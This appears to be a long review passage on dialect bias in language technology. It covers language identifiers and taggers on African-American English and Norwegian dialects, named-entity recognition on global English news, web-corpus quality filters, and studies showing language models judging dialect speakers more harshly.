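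Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py classified 13.2 per cent of the AAE-like tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6 per cent of the white-aligned ones. For Twitter's identifier, the figures were 8.4 and 5.9 per cent. Nearly all of these non-English classifications were wrong. The team checked 300 of these tweets by hand, and only 3 were clearly in another language.

The language of short tweets is harder to identify, and the most strongly AAE-like tweets were shorter than average. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length, using 20,000 tweets and four language identifiers. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each identifier was on white-aligned tweets than on AAE-like ones.

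| Words in the tweet | langid.py | IBM Watson | Microsoft Azure | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 11 to 15 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| More than 15 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −3.0 |

Tweet length does not fully explain the gap, but for three of the four programs most of the gap is in very short tweets, which make up 41.7 per cent of the AAE-like messages. Twitter's identifier recognised 54.0 per cent of very short AAE-like tweets and 73.7 per cent of white-aligned ones. Anyone who relied on it to gather opinions from such tweets would undercount African-American speakers by 27 per cent relative to white speakers.

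To correct this problem, Blodgett and colleagues also combined langid.py with their own model. The combined classifier accepts every message that langid.py classifies as English. It also accepts other messages if the model estimates that African-American, Hispanic and white vocabularies together make up at least 90 per cent of the mix. In a test on 2.2 million American tweets from 2014, recall (the share of English messages recognised as English) rose from 80.1 to 99.5 per cent on AAE-like messages and from 96.8 to 99.9 per cent on white-aligned ones. They checked roughly 600 messages by hand and found no foreign-language tweets wrongly accepted as English.

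The test behind the 99.5 per cent figure gives little information about AAE that the model fails to recognise, because the team used the same model to select the test messages. A message counted as AAE-like if the model put its African-American share above 80 per cent. Most such messages will also reach 90 per cent once the Hispanic and white shares are added. Across all 2.2 million tweets, where this problem does not arise, the share classified as English rose from 88.0 to 93.4 per cent, and nearly all the additions were correct.

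Newswire explains little or none of langid.py's error on AAE. *Cross-domain Feature Selection for Language Identification* (Lui and Baldwin, 2011) lists the program's training sources as European Union documents, web pages, Wikipedia, software translations and a collection of Reuters news. The Reuters collection covers thirteen languages, and English is not on the list published on the website of NIST, the American standards institute. The program must therefore have learned English from the other sources. Some of the web pages may have been news, but these sources include few conversations between friends. That gap supports the general argument about selection bias, but it also shows that replacing newswire with an encyclopedia and official documents would not solve the problem.

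### News from other countries

The AAE experiments change the dialect and, in most cases, the kind of text. In *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024) kept to newswire but changed the country.

The researchers collected 1,075 English-language news articles, about 674,000 words and punctuation marks, from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. Annotators in Ghana marked the names. The team tested programs trained on CoNLL-2003, the standard set of Reuters stories from 1996. The table shows the combined precision and recall score of one of the stronger systems, Stanford's Stanza with the language model RoBERTa, when trained only on CoNLL-2003 and when trained on both datasets.

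| Test articles | Trained on CoNLL-2003 | Loss compared with CoNLL-2003 articles | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.54 | – | 91.99 |
| Asia | 85.19 | 7.35 | 92.30 |
| Latin America | 83.24 | 9.30 | 89.66 |
| Africa | 83.11 | 9.43 | 89.27 |
| Middle East | 82.75 | 9.79 | 88.67 |
| Indigenous communities | 76.12 | 16.42 | 87.28 |

RoBERTa's pretraining on a large body of general text helped. CoreNLP is an older program without such pretraining, and its score fell from 89.27 on CoNLL-2003 to 70.47 on the worldwide articles and 60.87 on those from indigenous communities.

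Shan and colleagues name Oceania and Africa as the regions with the greatest losses. Their figures support this for the indigenous articles, but every system they tested by region did worse on the Middle East than on Africa. The indigenous part of the dataset has only 87 articles, of which about 17 were for testing, so a handful of unusual ones could have changed the score by several points.

The errors mostly involved names missing from the programs' training data. The system labelled Garma, an Indigenous Australian festival, as a place in a sentence about the prime minister's attendance "at Garma". It made no error when the team replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving", so the sentence itself was not the problem. It also split the name of the South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol, because most people in the training articles have one first name and one surname. These errors reflect a lack of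 information about places and people. The articles came from press organisations, and Shan and colleagues report no errors caused by regional grammar.

CoNLL-2003 is also much older than the worldwide articles, and different people labelled it. Shan and colleagues tested the effect of age by adding news from 2020, labelled in the CoNLL style, to the training data. This raised the score on the worldwide articles by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.8 from adding the worldwide training articles.

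They also checked whether the gain came simply from having more text. Starting with CoNLL-2003, they added training articles from every region except Asia, and the score on Asian articles rose from 85.19 to 88.51. When they instead added only the Asian articles, less than half as much text, it rose to 90.36. Local text was more useful, but articles about other parts of the world, which share few names with Asian news, still produced nearly two-thirds of that improvement. Some of the improvement from those articles probably came from learning this annotation team's labelling habits.

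Differences in labelling affected the scores. The CoNLL annotators marked "US$" as a name but not the yen, so programs trained on their work missed hundreds of mentions of rupees, bahts and riyals. In *SLENDER*, Ren and Teo (2025) found "Covid-19" labelled as a date and "Antisemitism" as a person in the worldwide dataset, and published a corrected test set. Part of the loss in every region may therefore come from disagreement between annotators. Such disagreement cannot easily explain why scores were so much lower on the indigenous articles than on the Asian ones, because the same team labelled both.

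Ren and Teo used the corrected test set to compare spaCy, a popular program trained mostly on American news, with Gemma-2-9B, a small language model that Google released in 2024. With the instructions that suited it best overall, Gemma beat spaCy in all five regions. Both programs did best on Asian articles, where spaCy scored 75.03 and Gemma scored 78.35. spaCy did worst on indigenous articles, scoring 64.18 to Gemma's 69.86. But when the researchers asked for the answers in a different format and gave three worked examples, Gemma did slightly better on the indigenous articles than on any others. A regional gap of this size can evidently depend on how researchers set up the task.

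With combined training, Stanza scored only half a point lower on the original Reuters stories and 11 points higher on the indigenous articles. The broader corpus that produced this gain was still made entirely of newswire. This fits the earlier thought experiment, in which more varied hiring would bring new names into print. For names, the main fault of the standard corpora is that the journalists behind them wrote from and about a small part of the world.

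### Norwegian dialect tweets

Dialect gaps also arise outside AAE and American race relations. Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and many people also write in their own dialect on social media. Barnes, Mæhlum and Touileb (2021) note in *NorDial* that Norwegians generally tolerate dialect in public life. Writing in dialect is therefore probably a weaker sign of a person's class or schooling in Norway than in many other countries.

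Mæhlum, Kåsen and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Norwegian Language Varieties on Twitter for Part-of-Speech*, tested taggers trained on either Bokmål or Nynorsk treebanks on 38 Bokmål, 31 Nynorsk and 35 dialect tweets from that collection. The spaCy version in the table was built on a language model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. The figures are percentages of words tagged correctly.

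| Tagger | Trained on | Bokmål tweets | Nynorsk tweets | Dialect tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | Bokmål | 86.6 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Stanza | Nynorsk | 45.8 | 82.8 | 52.0 |
| spaCy | Bokmål | 87.9 | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| spaCy | Nynorsk | 62.5 | 83.2 | 65.0 |

Stanza trained on Bokmål lost 17 points on dialect, somewhat more than the Stanford tagger lost on AAE. It did even worse on Nynorsk, which is taught in schools and has its own dictionaries. The loss therefore depends on how far the writing is from the training text, not on whether the variety is informal or lacks official status.

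The Bokmål version of spaCy lost only 4.6 points on dialect, which suggests that pretraining on a broad corpus can make up for much of what a treebank lacks. Yet the Nynorsk version, built on the same language model, lost 18 points between Nynorsk and dialect. Mæhlum and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because many of the dialect tweets were in central and northern dialects, which share more features with Bokmål. A sample with more western and southern dialects might have favoured Nynorsk.

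The test includes only about 1,100 words of dialect, too few to establish small differences between programs. The annotators also started from tags produced by Stanza's Bokmål version and corrected them, which may have raised that version's scores on all three kinds of tweet. Neither problem could produce gaps of 17 or 18 points.

Many of the mistakes were in small, frequent words. In standard Norwegian "å" is the "to" in "to go", but dialect writers also use it for "og" ("and"), which sounds the same in many dialects. Dialect pronouns such as "æ" ("I") also caused errors. Training on text from dialect speakers does not automatically help with such words. A simpler tagger got 63.4 per cent of words right on the dialect tweets after training on Bokmål, but only 43.9 per cent after training on transcripts of dialect speech, which follow spelling conventions that people on Twitter don't use.

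## News as the measure of quality in web-scale training data

The taggers and parsers in the earlier experiments learned mostly from small collections of news. Large language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a far larger corpus, mostly web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 76 per cent of them come from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web.

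The first premise of the case against newswire is that its authors are few and alike. This is false of Common Crawl as a whole, because so many people write for the web. But developers discard most of the pages they collect, partly with a quality filter, a program that decides which pages are good enough for pretraining. If the filter's standard comes from newspapers and similar prose, a small group of professional writers can still influence which of other people's pages are kept.

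### How a quality filter works

The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect reference texts that the developers consider good, along with a random sample of web pages.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two apart.
3. Use it to give every page a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of how likely the page is to belong with the reference texts.
4. Keep the pages with high scores.

Every page in the random sample counts as a bad example, even if it is well written, so nobody has to read and label the pages.

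Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe the filter for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made this method well known. Their reference texts were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which consists of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. The classifier worked from the words on each page. Instead of a fixed pass mark, the team used a rule with an element of chance. The program drew a random number for each page and kept the page if

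draw from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 > 1 − score

Most draws from this distribution are close to zero, and a few are much larger. In the version the team's software uses, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−9). A page is kept when the draw exceeds 1 − score, so its chance of being kept is (2 − score)^(−9).

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
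| 0.7 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Brown and colleagues used the random draw to keep a few pages unlike the reference texts. A page that scores 0.9 is still 16 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.5.

A smaller α makes the filter more lenient. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with α = 3 and a different classifier, and kept 24 per cent of its Common Crawl pages. With α = 9, it would have kept 6 per cent.

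### News in the reference texts

OpenAI did not release WebText, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines an open replica, OpenWebText. Nine of the ten sites that supply the most pages are news outlets, led by the BBC and the Guardian. Gururangan and colleagues write that mainstream news forms the "overwhelming majority" of the corpus, but their figures do not establish this. The nine outlets together supply only about 10 per cent of the pages. Smaller news sites must add to that, but the paper gives no total.

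News is also only part of the standard for quality. Gururangan and colleagues' replica of GPT-3's filter measures how similar a text is to a reference set drawn in equal amounts from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. If articles from the nine outlets are of average length, they make up about 3 per cent of that set.

### Scoring school newspapers

Most web pages carry no information about who wrote them, so it is hard to test whose writing a filter favours. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used American high school newspapers, which share a medium and a purpose and come from schools whose locations are known. They collected 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019, published by 1,410 schools that used the same website template, and scored each one with their replica. On held-out text, the replica distinguished reference texts from random web pages with 91.7 per cent accuracy.

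School articles tended to score lower than professional news. To compare schools, the team averaged each school's scores and fitted a regression to the averages for 968 schools. The regression estimates the effect of each school characteristic while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Wholly urban county rather than wholly rural | +6.9 |
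| 10 points more local adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public rather than private | +1.5 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose two public schools have the same ratio of students to teachers. One has 2,000 students and is in a wholly urban county, in an area where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The other has 250 students and is in a wholly rural county, in an area where 15 per cent of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. The regression predicts average scores of about 0.36 for the urban school and 0.22 for the rural one. GPT-3's rule would discard nearly everything from both schools, but it would be about twice as likely to keep an article with the urban school's average score (a 1.2 per cent chance) as one with the rural school's (0.6 per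 cent).

The finding about wealth is the least secure. The effect of home values was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the team added the racial make-up of the schools. It also disappeared, along with the effect of rural location, when they added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, which is closely related to both. Gururangan and colleagues prefer the original model because they find wealth and geography more plausible causes than parents' politics. Together, the characteristics in that model explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools' averages.

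Some of the difference between schools probably depends on what the students write about and at what length. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion articles, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, more than the difference between an urban and a rural county. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison of schools did not adjust for topic, length or pronoun use. If students at large urban schools write longer articles and more about national politics, the filter would favour them even if students everywhere used the same grammar.

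The sample also leaves out schools that had no newspaper website, and the regression excludes areas where the median home was worth $1 million or more. Gururangan and colleagues expect the poorest and richest schools to follow the same trend, but they could not test this.

### Reliable news, exam essays and prize-winning books

A filter that gave lower scores to rural students might be defensible if its scores tracked some other kind of merit. Gururangan and colleagues tested the scores against three other kinds.

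They first scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly. This is expected of a classifier that works from words and short phrases, since a false report can use the same vocabulary as a true one. The filter therefore selects writing that looks like news, whether or not the reporting is sound.

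The second test used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored 2 points lower than the baseline.

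They also scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The winning poetry and plays scored lower than the winning novels and non-fiction, and lower than fan fiction. Some of the winning books came from a collection that also supplied reference text for the filter, which may have raised the scores of the genres most common in that collection.

### Spam and benchmark scores

Defenders of quality filters can reply that much of the web is spam, boilerplate and machine-made text, and that filtering produces better models. The second point has good experimental support. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on smaller and smaller selections of the highest-scoring web pages. For most of the reference sets they tried, accuracy on a set of school science questions generally rose as the selection became stricter.

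The gain has limits. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained models on equal amounts of text selected with GPT-3's rule at six levels of strictness. According to Gururangan and colleagues' summary, aggressive filtering made the models worse at later tasks.

Developers can also remove most spam without a classifier trained on admired prose. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, known spam and language removed 84.6 per cent of them, and deleting copies cut the remainder by three-quarters. The team then applied a quality classifier to the 9.7 billion documents left. Rules can have their own bias, since language identifiers fail to recognise some AAE as English.

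A more basic weakness of the reply is that benchmark scores do not measure the harm critics allege. Science questions in standard English cannot measure how well a model handles a dialect. If a filter replaces dialect conversation with textbook prose, the score may well rise while the model gets worse for speakers of that dialect.

Nait Saada and colleagues also discovered that strict filtering often made a model worse at predicting the reference texts themselves. They explain this by what an ideal classifier calculates:

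score = p_ref ÷ (p_ref + p_web)

In this formula, p_ref is how common a kind of page is among the reference texts, and p_web is how common it is on the ordinary web. A page scores well only if it is more typical of the reference texts than of the web, however well written it is. Changing the reference texts can therefore change whether the classifier favours news. If news makes up 10 per cent of the ordinary web and 20 per cent of the reference texts, a classifier that recognises only the kind of page gives a news article 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 0.67. If news makes up only 1 per cent of the reference texts, the same article gets 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 0.09.

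### African-American English in open corpora

The first large corpora made from Common Crawl often relied on rules to filter pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used for C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 snapshot. One rule deleted every page that contained any word on a published list of obscene terms, and Dodge and colleagues found that it removed a disproportionate amount of AAE.

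In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended the audit to 12 open corpora. They classified documents with the model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets and census data, and counted a document as AAE if that was its most likely classification. The table shows selected results.

| Corpus | Share of documents classified as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
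| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 is rough, because it comes from a sample and the counts that Deas and colleagues report with it give 0.39 per cent instead.

According to counts by Deas and colleagues, the word list that separates the two versions of C4 removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those classified as AAE. The educational filter used to select FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb had a far stronger effect. A document classified as AAE was only about one-thirtieth as likely to pass it as the average document. Much of this may reflect register, since song lyrics and chat by white authors would also fail a test of educational value.

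The classifier is not very reliable on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE checked documents from C4, and their judgements imply that about 42 per cent of those with an AAE probability of at least 0.5 contained features of the dialect. The classifier did worst on documents to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Only 23 per cent of these contained such features, and many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares may therefore be lower than those in the table, although the classifier may also have missed AAE in long documents that are mostly in standard English.

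Deas and colleagues say AAE is underrepresented in every corpus compared with its speakers' share of the US population. That comparison is too strict, because people who speak AAE often write in standard English, particularly on formal websites. The absolute numbers are also less discouraging than the percentages. Dolma has 3.1 million documents classified as AAE, and even if only a third are genuine, that should be plenty for learning words such as "finna". FineWeb-Edu, however, has fewer than 16,000, before any correction for classification errors.

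Many of the texts that contain AAE features are poor evidence of how people speak. Close to 12 per cent of the documents classified as AAE in C4 share long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements, and most of the rest did not seem to be written by humans. A model trained on such text learns dialect words partly from people and programs that use them badly.

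### How filters score AAE

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of AAE-like and white-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the AAE-like documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which suggests that an encyclopedic standard doesn't necessarily work against dialect.

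The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it appears. The team selected documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8, but annotators of C4 had found AAE features in fewer than a third of documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low scores went to lists of search terms, which a good filter should reject. The AAE-like documents were also about a third shorter on average, and at least some filters give short documents lower scores.

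The team's second test used text more certain to be in the dialect, including transcripts of interviews with AAE speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts above both tweets and hip-hop lyrics. The test had no matching transcripts from white speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters score the two groups' conversation equally. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because little natural AAE conversation is on the web.

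Harm filters, which remove hateful or sexual material, can also disproportionately remove writing that mentions particular groups, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, tested the filters it found in them, and concluded that these filters make vulnerable groups' underrepresentation worse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list used for C4 flagged 77 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the other direction, so the result depends heavily on which words a developer bans.

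Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

### From news to questions and answers

Until about 2024, researchers mostly drew their reference texts from the same few places. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) tested filters on the pages of website owners who had described themselves. The classifiers it compared took their reference texts from Wikipedia, pages that Wikipedia cites, pages linked from Reddit, or GPT-3's mixture of sources. News can enter three of these four sets through Reddit links or Wikipedia citations.

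The best-known open filters have since moved away from that standard. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tried Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and an imitation of GPT-3's mixture as reference texts. For the filter behind their corpus, DCLM-Baseline, they chose another set, which combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, with highly rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The Olmo 3 team used the same reference texts and added two collections of conversations with chatbots.

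News does badly by this standard. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier in the same way and examined the pages that scored zero. Many were well-formed texts that resembled news articles, including one about companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some pages with perfect scores were nonsense. The paper attributes the low scores to news being common on the web but almost absent from the question-and-answer reference texts, a combination to which the formula above gives a low score. It presents examples but no count, so the size of the effect is unknown.

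Developers can also use the score to set how often a model trains on a page. The Olmo 3 team divided the pages on each topic into 20 tiers by quality score and repeated the highest-scoring pages. In their example, the lowest 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the same system, with a quality classifier that Beam's developers made themselves and judged against the DCLM classifier as a baseline.

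A second type of filter selects pages for their educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a large language model score sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller model to predict those scores. Developers who use the filter keep pages that reach a chosen score, usually 3. The filter is widely used. For example, *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained on FineWeb-Edu and on a version of the DCLM corpus that had passed through the same filter.

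These marks depend on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average mark from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar filters rose more. Depending on the filter, between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the pages scored 2 or less before rewriting and reached the pass mark of 3 afterwards. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, so style may not account for the whole rise. But the results suggest that an informal explanation of a subject is less likely to enter the corpus than one that gives the same facts in the style of an encyclopedia.

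News no longer sets the standard for these corpora. The broader concern about selection still applies, because a few reference collections, or one model's ratings of educational value, determine which of billions of pages are selected. The main influences on selection now include Reddit users who write popular explanations, people who chat with AI systems, and the language models that generated some of the reference text or rated the sample pages. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures in which 71 per cent of Reddit users were male and 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29, almost the reverse of the age profile that critics attributed to newspapers.

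### News in current training data

Many pretraining corpora once included news as a separate source. Gururangan and colleagues list a collection of news pages from Common Crawl among the sources for RoBERTa (2019), and a component called "News" for Google DeepMind's Gopher (2021).

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has six sources, none of them a news collection: web pages, academic documents, computer code, scientific papers, mathematical web pages, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. The web pages include news articles, but the published breakdown does not show how many. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as politics, but not by format, which would have separated news reports from blog posts on the same subject.

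Developers who judge text by benchmark scores have little reason to add more news. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compares the accuracy of models trained on different registers of web text on standard benchmarks. The model trained on news did far worse than one trained on narrative text in general, which includes news. Descriptions and how-to instructions gave the best results among the individual registers. A mixture of instructive and informational text did even better than the full web corpus. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so this ranking is weak evidence of how well each model would handle a reader's letter or a text message.

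Commercial developers also obtain news under licence. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in 2023 and with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, in 2024. A licence may cover the display of articles in a chatbot's answers as well as training, so a deal does not show how much news a model was trained on. OpenAI and Meta have not released the training corpora for GPT-4o and Llama 3, so Deas and colleagues could not audit them, and the share of news in them is unknown.

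## How large language models handle different groups' language

Developers now train language models on so much text that even a rare dialect can appear in millions of documents, which may be enough for a model to understand it. But a model can correctly answer a question written in a dialect and still rate the writer as uneducated, or reply with a caricature of the writer's speech. Recent tests show clear improvement in how well newer models understand dialects, but not in how they judge the people who use them or how well they write in them.

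### The same question in two dialects

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions in both standard English and African-American English (AAE). The questions come from seven existing benchmarks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote them in AAE and checked each other's wording. Non-speakers then checked that no essential information was missing.

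The team tested its models between September and December 2024. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a modified version of ReDial on newer ones. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly. (The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

| Model | Tested by | Standard English | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lin and colleagues | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
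| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | Lin and colleagues | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lin and colleagues | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| o1 | Lin and colleagues | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | Yang | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | Yang | 63.3 | 59.6 | 3.7 |
| Largest Qwen 3 model, with reasoning | Yang | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |

Planning problems, which involve working out how long a set of steps will take, make up a fifth of ReDial but account for 80 per cent of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap. The model's accuracy on them fell from 78.3 per cent in standard English to 31.2 per cent in AAE. When the team told GPT-4o to think step by step, its accuracy on the AAE versions rose to 66.2 per cent. The model could evidently follow many of the questions it had got wrong, but needed a prompt to work through them.

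Models that reason before answering have a smaller gap, but it doesn't seem to have narrowed since late 2024. The figures for o1 and GPT-5.5 are only roughly comparable, because Yang turned the questions into multiple choice, corrected errors and required planning answers in seconds. All eight models in Yang's test did worse overall in AAE, with or without reasoning. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the gap is 37 questions in 1,200, which means about a third more wrong answers for someone who asks in AAE.

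Unfamiliar spelling and grammar do not seem to explain the whole gap. Lin and colleagues added errors to the standard questions until they were as hard for three models to predict as the AAE versions. The two larger models still did worse on the AAE versions. The team also used a program to insert well-known AAE constructions into the standard questions, which lowered performance less than the human rewriting did.

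The human writers changed idioms as well as grammar, for instance by writing "wrap it up" where the original had "encode the answer". Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that real dialect has conversational habits that no list of rules captures. But "wrap it up" is less precise than "encode", so some of the rewritten questions may be vaguer than the originals. Asking AAE speakers to solve both versions would show how much the vagueness matters.

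Language models have also done worse in tests on other varieties of English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) summarises two of these tests. In one, models were worse at predicting a target word in Indian English conversations than in American ones. In the other, accuracy fell on five underrepresented English dialects across 12 datasets.

*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify national varieties such as Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English. It concludes that a model that cannot identify the variety "cannot reliably understand the user's request". This conclusion does not follow, because people can understand a speaker without identifying the variety, as they often do with Canadians.

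### What a model infers about the speaker

Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners to describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this method, known as the matched guise, to language models:

1. Take a tweet *t* in AAE and a translation into standard English.
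2. Put each into a prompt *v*, such as "a person who says *t* tends to be".
3. Record P(x | v(t)), the probability that the model gives to a word *x*, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", as the continuation.
4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions.

The prompt never mentions race, and both versions mean the same thing, so any difference in the model's responses must come from the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs, and added unpaired tweets because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

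The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than those in any recorded survey of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans, including one from 1933. When the prompts asked about African Americans directly, the adjectives were much more positive. GPT-4, for example, produced only positive adjectives when asked directly and only negative ones in response to the dialect.

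Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to decide imaginary trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used AAE and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of AAE users and 22.8 per cent of standard English users. No court decides cases this way, so these figures measure how strongly the models associate dialect with criminality and do not predict real sentences. The models also matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs.

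The same test produced no comparable pattern on Appalachian English or on text with random errors, so a general bias against unusual text cannot explain the results. Larger models predicted AAE text more accurately than smaller ones but had stronger negative associations with it.

Newer models still draw such inferences. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the AAE version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, its author educated 69 points less often, and its author hireable 31 points less often. Every model showed all three differences.

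The result for professional tone is the weakest evidence of prejudice, because a reader might call any informal text unprofessional, and Törnberg did not include informal standard English for comparison. Informality is a weaker explanation for the gap in hireability, which is a judgement about the person. The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed from a list of features of African American English (AAE).

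Törnberg also tested names, and every model rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. Developers may have trained their models against the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for, but not against discrimination by dialect.

Two other studies support this explanation. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the same tweet pairs for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against AAE grew when a model rated both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants, and grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, got more favourable answers when they made race explicit, but they named a racial group rather than a dialect.

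*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model it tested associated dialect speakers with "uneducated" more strongly when the prompt labelled them as dialect speakers. Safety training can evidently teach a model to speak well of a racial group without teaching it to speak well of the way that group talks.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from prestige by comparing standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and standard Nigerian English in prompts about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They compared each adjective's log probability after a sentence in one of the other three varieties with its log probability after the American sentence. Across ten open models, the log probability of negative adjectives was higher by an average of 0.154 for AAE and 0.123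 for Pidgin, making them about 17 and 13 per cent more likely. For standard Nigerian English, it was lower by an average of 0.167, making them about 15 per cent less likely.

On this evidence, the models do not penalise everything Nigerian. But the AAE came from real tweets, while a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two Nigerians checked them. The standard Nigerian sentences were also more predictable to the models than the American ones, and may have scored well because they were the kind of tidy prose that models produce. Some of the other differences don't look like stereotypes. In the roommate prompts, for example, Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" by about the same amount.

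### Answering in dialect

Abdullah and Orji describe an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues (2024), who sent messages from native speakers of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models replied overwhelmingly in standard American English. The speakers also rated replies to less prestigious varieties as more condescending and more stereotyped.

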